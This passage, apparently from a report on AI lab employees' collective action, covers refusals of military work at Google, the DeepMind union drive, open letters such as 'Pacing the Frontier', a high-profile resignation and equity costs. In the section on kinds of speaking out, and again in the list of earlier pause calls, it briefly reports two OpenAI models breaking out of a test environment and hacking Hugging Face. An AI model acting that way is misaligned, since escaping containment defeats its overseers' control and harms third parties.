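Google also eventually built air-gapped systems. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that the company could host Top Secret work for the Defense Department on an air-gapped cloud service. SiliconANGLE (2024) covered the announcement that April, about six years after the nine engineers refused. Their refusal can't account for all of that time, since a company as large as Google could have assigned a new team whenever it thought the business was worthwhile.

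In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after making that concession. In the new version, quoted in Fortune (2025), Google said that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and an anonymous DeepMind researcher said about a thousand eventually signed. This time the company told staff it was proud to work with the military. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why staff had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had made technology workers easier to intimidate, and a former employee who had resigned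 over Maven said Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft had accepted similar terms, while the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing them.

The two disputes also differ in how easily employees could refuse the work involved. The air gap was a distinct piece of engineering that nine people could decline to build. The 2026 deal covered Gemini, which thousands of people improve for all sorts of customers, so hardly anyone had a specifically military task to refuse.

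### The DeepMind campaign

The Gemini deal gave new energy to a union drive at Google DeepMind's London office. In early May 2026, employees asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and another union, Unite. News reports highlighted a 98% vote in favour, but Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, explains that only CWU members at DeepMind had voted. The result therefore doesn't measure support among the roughly 1,000 London staff whom the unions hoped to represent, who had not yet had a ballot.

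The DeepMind workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its promises about weapons and surveillance, and set up an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse work that violates their ethical or moral beliefs, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*.

A right to refuse particular work would make refusing much safer for each employee, which might encourage more people to do it. But it wouldn't commit anyone to refuse, and a manager could respect it while giving the project to someone else. Hospitals do something similar when a doctor objects to a procedure and a colleague performs it. The right would give the most leverage to employees whose skills are scarce, or to a large group who had agreed to use it at the same time.

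A right to refuse military projects would also be hard to apply to general-purpose models. A DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork acknowledged that models can easily be useful outside the setting they were trained for, so engineers may contribute to a weapon without intending to. Someone who improves Gemini's ability to interpret images may help a hospital and a drone operator equally. The right would not cover that work unless Google accepted a very broad interpretation of it.

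In the proposed research strikes, staff would deal with this by withholding improvements to the general-purpose product. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind staff around the world were considering whether to refuse work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini.

A research strike would be hard for managers to police because most research ideas fail, and a manager can't easily distinguish a researcher who is out of ideas from one who is withholding a good one. But management has no reason to make concessions to end a strike that nobody can detect. Strikers would have to announce what they were doing, at least as a group, which would make them somewhat easier to identify. They would also have to agree on what counts as a significant improvement, because a researcher who fixes small faults in Gemini every day might break no rule and still make it considerably better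 over a few months.

Google rejected the unions' request for recognition in a letter dated 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Muvija M (2026) reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* that the two sides had 20 working days for talks and could extend that period. If talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to require Google to recognise them.

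Union recognition might not give DeepMind staff a right to refuse work. Their request covered bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and Newswav reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be outside its scope. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says the company has since argued that staff can negotiate about holiday pay and hours but not about which contracts or technologies they work on. DeepMind could still voluntarily agree to discuss a right of refusal, and is more likely to do so if it fears losing people.

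As of 1 December 2026, the ballot had not yet been held. It would decide whether the unions could negotiate for about 1,200 London employees, and organisers hoped that more than half would vote. There were no known reports that a research strike had begun. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who had supported the union before resigning over military contracts, told Steinhorn that she was not claiming a strike was close, but she thought the labs could not withstand one.

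She may be right about the leverage. People involved in the campaign said DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and the field moves so fast that a model may be out of date before a new hire has learned to work on it. DeepMind had avoided layoffs for years and worried about people leaving. But DeepMind has about a dozen offices elsewhere in Europe and in North America, so Google could move some of the refused work there. A London strike would be much stronger if researchers in those offices had promised not to take that work.

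### Scientists who control their own research

University scientists have more freedom than lab employees to choose what they work on. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". Signatories promised not to seek or accept money from the programme. They believed that a reliable shield was technically impossible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

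By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists, engineers and graduate students had signed, including 15 Nobel laureates and more than half of the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. Unlike a conditional pledge, the promise applied to each person immediately, whatever others did. Most signatories could keep it because they had other funding and nobody could dismiss them for not applying for a particular grant.

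The programme does not seem to have run short of researchers, even though thousands refused to work on it. Officials said universities had sent in far more proposals than it could fund, and most of the budget went to weapons laboratories and defence companies, whose staff had largely not signed. Many signatories worked in fields that SDI would probably never have funded.

The boycott probably had more effect on politics. It made it harder for the government to claim that scientists supported the plan, and members of Congress who wanted to spend less could point to the signatures. For 1987 Congress approved about a third less money than the administration had requested. Congress also had other reasons to cut spending, including a large budget deficit, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed. SDI continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and concentrated on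 defences against shorter-range missiles. By then the government had spent about $30 billion on it.

The mirror life moratorium came much closer to stopping the work itself. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, and natural life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

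In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about this danger in the journal *Science* and urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such work. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks.

A few refusals could matter a great deal here because very few people had the skills to make serious progress. They also ran their own laboratories, so no manager could give the project to someone else. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and no company had billions of dollars at stake. They gave up an interesting research goal but could use the same skills on other problems.

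Even so, they had trouble deciding which work to stop. Single mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 2024 article did not recommend abandoning them. Scientists have since disagreed over mirror ribosomes, which would assemble mirror proteins. They could make those drugs far easier to produce, but they would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Interpretability researchers face much the same question of when a useful tool brings people too close to building something dangerous.

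The moratorium is recent, and scientists might not have built a mirror cell by now even without it. It is also a poor guide to what ordinary AI lab employees could do. They don't own the computers, the data or the unfinished models, and someone else decides what happens to a project after they stop working on it. The closest equivalents to Adamala at an AI lab are the few senior researchers who decide what large teams try next. If they refused to pursue a line of research, the lab might struggle to find someone else to lead it.

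### How much time a stoppage buys

Even if refusals stop a training run, they could delay dangerous AI by much less time than the stoppage lasts. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

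The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress works, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But it isn't hard to see how most of a delay could disappear. Suppose a training run would take 90 days, and the lab starts it 42 days late. While they wait, researchers find a way to get the same result with a fifth less computing. The run now takes 72 days, and the lab finishes

42 + 72 − 90 = 24 days late.

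If a rival was only 10 days behind, the rival reaches the same point first, and the world gains only 10 days. The gain could shrink further if the waiting lab uses the idle chips for experiments that improve later models.

Anthropic's delay was also a decision by management, so it doesn't show that employees could force one. A research strike would affect different work from that delay. Once a training run has begun, a small team can keep it going, whereas finding better methods takes many researchers. If those researchers stopped work for 42 days just after a run had started, the current model might still arrive on time, but the strike would set back the next one. If the engineers running the computers stopped instead, the current model would be late but research would continue. A pledge meant to slow both would need signatures from both groups, preferably at several labs.

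A year-long halt to training might delay progress by more than eight or nine times as much as a six-week halt. Researchers can fill six weeks with work they had meant to do anyway, but over a year they would have more trouble making progress without a new large model to study. The longer halt would also give rivals more time to catch up.

A short stoppage can still be worthwhile if people use the time well. Six weeks might be long enough to fix a security flaw, finish a safety test or let a government inspect a model before release. Signatories who want one of these could refuse to work on the release until it is done. Managers could grant that demand, and everyone would know when the refusal was over. Signatories who want AI to arrive later would need to stop far more work for far longer.

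### Going back to work

Refusing work is the easiest of the three actions for employees to undo in the first few weeks. Returning to the work gets harder after that, because their replacements learn the project, the code changes, and a manager may not want to remove people who stayed. Refusers who spent six months on other work might find that their old jobs no longer exist, even if nobody meant to punish them. They still have a salary and colleagues, though, and can look for another role inside the lab.

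The lab can also recover easily, especially if it kept the project's code and data. It can restart the run when the refusers return or when it has enough replacements. In the first project of the worked example, the refusers have leverage over the lab for five months. After that, the lab has four other people who can do the job, so refusing the same task again would achieve little.

Management can also withdraw its concessions later. In 2025, Google replaced its promises on weapons and surveillance by editing a web page. Staff could in principle have refused work again, but many of the 2018 organisers had left, and the company had since dismissed employees who protested against another military contract. Signatories who win a concession would do well to get it written into their employment contracts, which are harder for a company to change than a statement of principles.

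## Speaking out together and its effect

Speaking out takes no labour away from the lab, because even a hundred employees could sign a public warning and keep training its next model. Any pressure on the lab comes from the people who read the warning, including colleagues who hadn't known how others felt.

An employee's leverage when speaking out therefore depends on what they know and whether people believe them, and much less on how hard they would be to replace. If one of the 200 people who can check training data refuses to do it, the lab barely notices, but the same person would cause a scandal by revealing that managers ignored stolen medical records in the data.

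Unlike a threat to resign, a joint statement has most of its effect after it comes out, because executives have little reason to make concessions just to stop staff from expressing an opinion.

### Four kinds of speaking out

The mildest kind of joint statement is a shared opinion, such as "we think AI development is moving too fast". Readers learn what the signatories believe but get no evidence for it.

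Signatories can base a warning on public facts and explain why those facts should worry people. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An engineer who builds such environments could explain how hard they are to secure, without revealing anything new about OpenAI.

Employees can also report confidentially to an authority such as a regulator, which, unlike a newspaper, may be able to demand documents and question managers. But the authority can only help if it has power over the problem and staff who understand it, and the public may never hear about the report. A confidential report isn't a joint disclosure, though several employees could make such a report together.

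The last kind is publishing confidential facts, which also reveals them to rival labs. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the US securities regulator and the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. Some contained the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Within two weeks of the first articles, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. Haugen acted alone, and the documents were persuasive because people didn't have to rely on her account of them.

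A statement of opinion can also disclose information. Someone who writes "I have seen test results that frighten me" is revealing that such results exist. The organisers of a pledge therefore need to settle the exact text before anyone signs.

### What speaking at the same time adds

Several people who saw the same thing are more convincing than one. Take a claim that a lab skipped a safety test before releasing a model, and an outsider who gives it a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. An employee in a position to know would make this claim 60% of the time if it were true, and 20% of the time if it were false, through a mistake or a grudge. Hearing it from one such employee multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 20 = 3. If the witnesses are independent, each further one triples the odds again:

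| Independent witnesses | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

If only one employee saw the evidence and the three others who signed the letter are repeating what that person told them, the probability stays at 25%. Witnesses are independent only if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by another more likely, so four people who misread the same chart are no better than one.

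The outsider should also consider the people who could have spoken and didn't. Suppose ten employees were in a position to know and six of them kept quiet. With the same figures, an employee stays silent 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so each silence halves the odds. Six silences divide the odds by 64, and the probability drops from 90% to about 12%.

Silence is strong evidence against the witnesses' claim only when employees can speak safely. If they are so afraid for their jobs that they would speak only 6% of the time when the claim is true and 2% when it is false, each employee who speaks still triples the odds that it is true, but each one who stays silent barely changes them. The outsider ends up about 88% confident that the claim is true.

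People often confuse the claim that many AI researchers fear a catastrophe with the claim that a catastrophe is likely. By the same reasoning, a letter in which hundreds of researchers say they are afraid is strong evidence for the first claim, because each one knows their own fear first-hand. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because they have read the same papers and discussed them with the same colleagues.

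Publishing every name at once also means that nobody has to go first. If the letter is published only after, say, 200 people have signed, nobody risks being one of only a few people named. An employer who wants to punish whoever started the letter must find out who that was, which is harder if people outside the company organised it.

The third benefit is for the signatories. Ten researchers might each worry about their lab's next model and assume that the other nine don't. They could learn from a private survey how many agree, but a researcher who read the results wouldn't know whether the others had read or believed them. Once all ten names are on a public page, each researcher knows that the others are worried, and knows that they all know it, which philosophers call *common knowledge*. This matters for anything the ten might do next, because most people will take a risk only if they expect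 others to take it with them.

### Three joint statements

Thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. About half withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The signers asked AI companies to accept open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed.

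The signatories gave few examples of such risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then admitted after the story came out that it had tried an early version in India before a joint safety board had reviewed the tests. This one checkable claim got a clearer answer than the rest of the campaign, since OpenAI replied to the letter that it was proud of its safety record and had an anonymous hotline for staff. California has since passed protections for some lab employees who report serious risks, but many other people had campaigned for those.

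The second statement, "We Will Not Be Divided", came out in late February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it dropped certain limits on the use of its models. Employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers were again anonymous, but all were verified as current employees. The organisers came from outside both companies.

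The signatories argued that the government was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. By publishing their names together, they could show each company's management that staff at its rival were resisting too. That Friday, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But by the time Google agreed to "any lawful purpose" in April, OpenAI had already accepted similar terms. The letter's demand was easy to understand, but the companies didn't meet it.

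Far more people signed "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made on 28 July, the day of its release, has 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The list includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. By September there were more than 1,300 signatories. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei and several of Anthropic's founders.

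They asked the US government only to help develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, not to slow any company down. Their success is hard to judge because the request has no date or budget, and the government could claim to have met it by holding a few meetings.

### What a company's approval does to a signature

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. An employee of either company could sign without contradicting management, and some may have felt that not signing would look odd.

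A signature on an open letter can be much weaker evidence of concern when management supports the letter. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are seriously worried about AI and 700 aren't. If management opposes the letter, perhaps 20% of the worried staff and 1% of the others sign it. That is 60 + 7 = 67 signatures, about 90% of them from worried people. If management supports the letter, perhaps half of the worried staff and 30% of the others sign. That is 150 + 210 = 360 signatures, more than five times as many, but only about 42% of them come from worried people.

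Signing rates varied between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the release, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Management's attitude may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI.

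Signing still carried some risk even with this approval, and about a quarter of the signatories hid their names. Some may have worried about online abuse or what a future employer would think, and not everyone worked for a company that had endorsed the letter.

Approval of one letter also did not cover everything employees might tell outsiders. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had signed the letter too.

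Some critics treat such statements as a kind of advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, rejects the idea that this is what motivates the employees. He works at Google, signed because he agreed with the text, and believes that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. He may well be right, but a stranger can't tell from the list who is sincere, because self-interested employees would also sign a letter that requires no sacrifice.

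The endorsements are still useful. OpenAI said it believed AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it. Employees can quote that back to the company if it later dismisses the whole idea.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was one of the 533 Anthropic employees on the July list, where hardly anyone noticed him. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

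Others had resigned with similar warnings and drawn far less attention. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views and Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Coxon gave his opinion of OpenAI and Anthropic and added some testimony, but he published no secret documents. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but admit in private to being afraid. When asked for specifics, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried it might cut corners later.

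His colleagues could confirm his account of private fears because they shared them. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people reliably does what they intend. Marks wrote that concern among AI company employees increases with seniority. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

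These replies turned one man's resignation into an unplanned joint disclosure. paddo thinks they explain its reach and calls what happened a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a view private voice it once they see others do so. The computer scientist Cal Newport also found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

Researchers had given similar estimates before. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it. In September, many people learned that staff responsible for safety at a leading lab believed such figures and would say so under their own names.

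Colleagues' support can't be the whole explanation, though, because the hacking incidents that summer had already alarmed people and Coxon had prepared the launch. Skeptics found that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post.

He also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Giving up those shares is a better answer to the advertising charge than any signature on the July letter, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

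### What followed, and what he caused

Within about two days, US senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) observed in *AISN #81* that other chief executives also called for a slowdown, which drew still more attention to AI risk.

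It would be easy to read all this as the result of one resignation. But much of it had begun earlier:

- Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June.
- Altman had said that the Hugging Face attack, disclosed on 21 July, forced OpenAI to pause its own training.
- Members of Congress had already introduced a bill that would let the government suspend models posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and another that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes both.
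- Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause development.
- Hours before Coxon posted, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, had publicly asked himself whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Coxon's post clearly prompted the direct replies. Hubinger and Marks were answering him, and Amodei would have had no reason to tell CNN that he agreed with Coxon without it. The post probably also gave politicians a reason to comment that week. Its influence on Amodei's essay is much less certain. The essay came out four days later and dealt with the same concerns, but Amodei had signed the July petition, and four chief executives took part in the launch, which suggests that preparations had started earlier.

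The two men also wanted different things. Coxon wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Agreeing with Coxon about the danger did not commit Anthropic to any action. Anthropic delayed a training run in November, but too much else had happened by then to credit the delay to one post.

Public attention is therefore the best-supported effect. Lichtenberg suggests that the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, had widened. If so, Coxon may have helped widen it, or he may have been the first to post something dramatic after it widened.

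### Do joint letters say too little?

People made the same complaint about Coxon as about the letters. Forlini (2026) objected that he didn't tell people what to do about the danger. That is slightly unfair, since he did mention a temporary ban, but few readers could have named a decision he wanted a particular company to make.

Platformer criticised the signatories of "A Right to Warn" for saying very little about what safe development would look like in practice, but acknowledged that confidentiality agreements may have stopped them from saying more. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, went through "Pacing the Frontier" clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He thought that engineers who believed a bridge might well collapse would never start by saying that it could improve people's commutes.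 Tim Fist pointed out that the signatories had not specified what the government should do or offered evidence that would convince lawmakers.

In reply, thezvi argued that stronger wording would have lost many signatories. Soares wanted the statement to say that society may need the option to "stop" before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with that sentence but supported leaving it out. People could sign the actual text whether they wanted a slowdown soon or only wanted the tools to be ready.

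The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed, even though they signed the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Another OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping".

That breadth does no harm for some purposes. A reader of thezvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that officials know they don't understand AI well, and that a credible public statement gives them cover to act. A thousand signatures help with that even if the signatories disagree about details. Another reader thought open letters work mainly when they put pressure on the signatories' own managers, as the OpenAI staff letter did in 2023.

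Someone planning a pledge should worry more about how broad the statement is. If Gao and Ball each count as one signature, the total is a poor guide to how many people would refuse work or resign. Organisers could keep a broad statement and let each signatory tick more specific demands underneath it, such as an outside safety test before the next release. They might get 1,000 names on the statement and 150 on a particular demand. The smaller number would be less impressive, but it would give management a specific demand to accept or refuse.

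### Taking it back

A signatory who comes to think that the labs are being careful enough can say so right away, and may even be more persuasive for having changed their mind, but they can't erase the fact that they signed. akrolsmir's copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list was online within a day of the letter's release, so removing a name from the official site would not remove it everywhere.

If the signatories of a warning based on public facts have misread a test result, they can publish a correction. Fewer people will probably read the correction than read the warning, and the mistake will make the signatories' next warning less credible.

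Disclosing confidential facts is different because it can't be undone once a rival lab has learned a training method or a criminal has learned of a security flaw. Acting together can increase the danger, since signatories might each reveal a detail that seems harmless alone but is dangerous when combined with the others. They can reduce the danger by revealing, for example, that a lab skipped a test without explaining how to do what the test was meant to detect.

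Mistakes are easier to correct in a confidential report to an authority than in a public statement. The authority can check the claims before anyone else sees them, and employees can correct what they got wrong, although they may not be able to stop an investigation once it has begun. They can still consider going public if the authority does nothing, but it is too late to report confidentially once they have published.

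## What each action costs the employee

Frontier labs pay much of their researchers' income in shares, which employees receive over several years. Employees who resign give up their salary and the shares they have not yet received. Those who refuse a project or sign a warning lose nothing at first, but could lose the same shares if the lab dismisses them for it.

### How labs pay their staff

A new employee usually gets a salary and a grant of shares that *vests*, which means the employee comes to own it in instalments, often over four years. Many companies also make new staff wait a year for the first instalment. After this "cliff", the first 25% of the grant vests (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). An employee with a $4 million grant who leaves after 18 months would typically keep $1.5 million and forfeit $2.5 million.

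Competition for staff has shortened the wait for new employees' first shares. OpenAI cut it from twelve months to six in April 2025, and xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI abolished the wait that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. OpenAI was presumably thinking of ambitious research, but the change also protects a new hire who refuses a project, which Coxon's terms at Anthropic did not.

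OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people. Salaries for many roles start above $200,000 (Fore 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Some research and engineering staff also received one-time bonuses in 2025, in some cases worth several million dollars each, according to CTech.

Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month on compensation in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $1.3 million a year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), which cites the company's updated prospectus. This average isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which covers only shares and comes from a year earlier. A few very large packages can also pull an average well above what most people earn. There is no known public average for Google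 DeepMind, whose staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

A grant is usually a fixed number of shares, so an employee who joined before the price rose may have far more to lose than the value in the original offer. If the price has quadrupled since then, unvested shares originally worth $500,000 are now worth $2 million.

### When employees can sell

Employees generally can't sell shares in a private company until the company arranges or approves a sale. Fortune (2026) quoted Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, as saying his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He owned them outright but still worried about what would happen to them. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026.

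Anthropic went public in November. Companies that go public usually impose a *lock-up*, a period when existing shareholders may not sell. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), employees, former employees, consultants and some directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. About 1.3 billion more shares come out of the lock-up in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest follow over the next year. Former employees could also sell in the first of these batches, so leaving Anthropic did not in itself stop anyone from selling.

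The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported that, before the listing, Anthropic had considered making rank-and-file staff sell through preset trading plans. Under such a plan, an employee who suddenly decided to resign couldn't sell all their shares first. Even without this restriction, if a signatory knows that 300 colleagues are about to quit and sells before the public finds out, regulators might treat the sale as insider trading.

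A stock market listing can make a pledge easier to sign, since a researcher who has sold $5 million of shares can afford to lose next year's pay. But employees who still hold shares have a reason to want the lab to keep growing. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, which cut the value of 50,000 shares by about $1.2 million. If a pledge caused a similar fall, every employee with shares would lose money, including those who hadn't signed.

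### One researcher and four actions

The cost of an action has a part the employee is sure to pay and a part that depends on how the lab responds:

expected cost = certain loss + chance of dismissal × further loss if dismissed

Suppose a researcher earns $100,000 a month, with $25,000 in salary and $75,000 in vesting shares. If she carried on as usual, she would earn $1.2 million over the next twelve months. She could get a job outside capability work that pays $25,000 a month. These numbers, and the chances of dismissal below, are invented.

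If she resigns, she announces it two months ahead, works until then on full pay and goes straight into the new job. She loses 10 × $75,000 = $750,000. If the lab dismisses her instead, she leaves the same day and takes four months to find the new job. She then loses twelve months of shares and four months of salary:

12 × $75,000 + 4 × $25,000 = $1,000,000.

Three months of approved unpaid leave would cost her $300,000 (3 × $100,000). If the lab dismissed her on her return, she would lose another $775,000 over the remaining nine months.

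| Action | Certain loss | Chance of dismissal | Further loss if dismissed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign | $750,000 | None | None | $750,000 |
| Take three months' unpaid leave | $300,000 | 4% | $775,000 | $331,000 |
| Refuse a project | $0 | 20% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Sign a public statement | $0 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |

Each percentage point added to the chance of dismissal raises the cost of refusing by $10,000. Refusing costs about as much as the leave if the chance is 33%, and as much as resigning if it is 75%. If she thinks the chance is above 75%, she would lose less by resigning on a date she chose. That threshold falls to about 72% if managers also cut $10,000 a month from the pay of employees who refuse and keep their jobs.

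Resigning has this advantage only if the lab lets her work out her two months. If the lab sends her home and stops her pay the day she announces her plans, resigning costs the same $1,000,000 as dismissal. Refusing then has a lower expected cost, unless she is certain to be dismissed for it.

The ranking also depends on how many unvested shares she has. If she had three years of vesting left instead of one, and the other inputs stayed the same, resigning would cost her $2.55 million, refusing $560,000 and the leave $403,000. The leave would then be cheaper than refusing. So colleagues who agree about the risks of AI may reasonably disagree about which action they can afford.

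The terms of a pledge can also raise the cost of quitting. If she could move to a rival lab at the same pay, resigning would cost her almost nothing. She loses $750,000 only because she has promised to stay out of capability work.

Publishing confidential test results would cost the employee much more than signing an opinion. If it raised the chance of dismissal from 2% to 60%, the expected cost would be $600,000, plus any legal bills.

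Averages don't reflect how people feel about risk. Refusing costs the researcher $200,000 on average, but she faces a one-in-five chance of losing $1,000,000 and a four-in-five chance of losing nothing. Someone with a large mortgage might prefer the near-certain loss of $331,000 from taking leave. The example also leaves out any compensation the researcher might win if dismissed, and assumes a fixed chance of dismissal, although that chance may fall as more colleagues join in.

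### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI also risked losing equity they had already earned. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

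Employees who leave normally forfeit only what hasn't vested. Business Insider quoted a California employment lawyer who called the threat to take back vested shares "egregious and unusual". The threat most affected people who wanted to resign and speak out. If the researcher in the example already owned $2 million of shares, resigning and then criticising the company could have cost her $2.75 million instead of $750,000.

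Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. Time puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. He said it was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

After Piper's report, Altman apologised in a statement reprinted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on that last claim. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.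 Business Insider describes one of them, from April 2023, as incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman may not have read every clause, but he had at least approved the arrangement.

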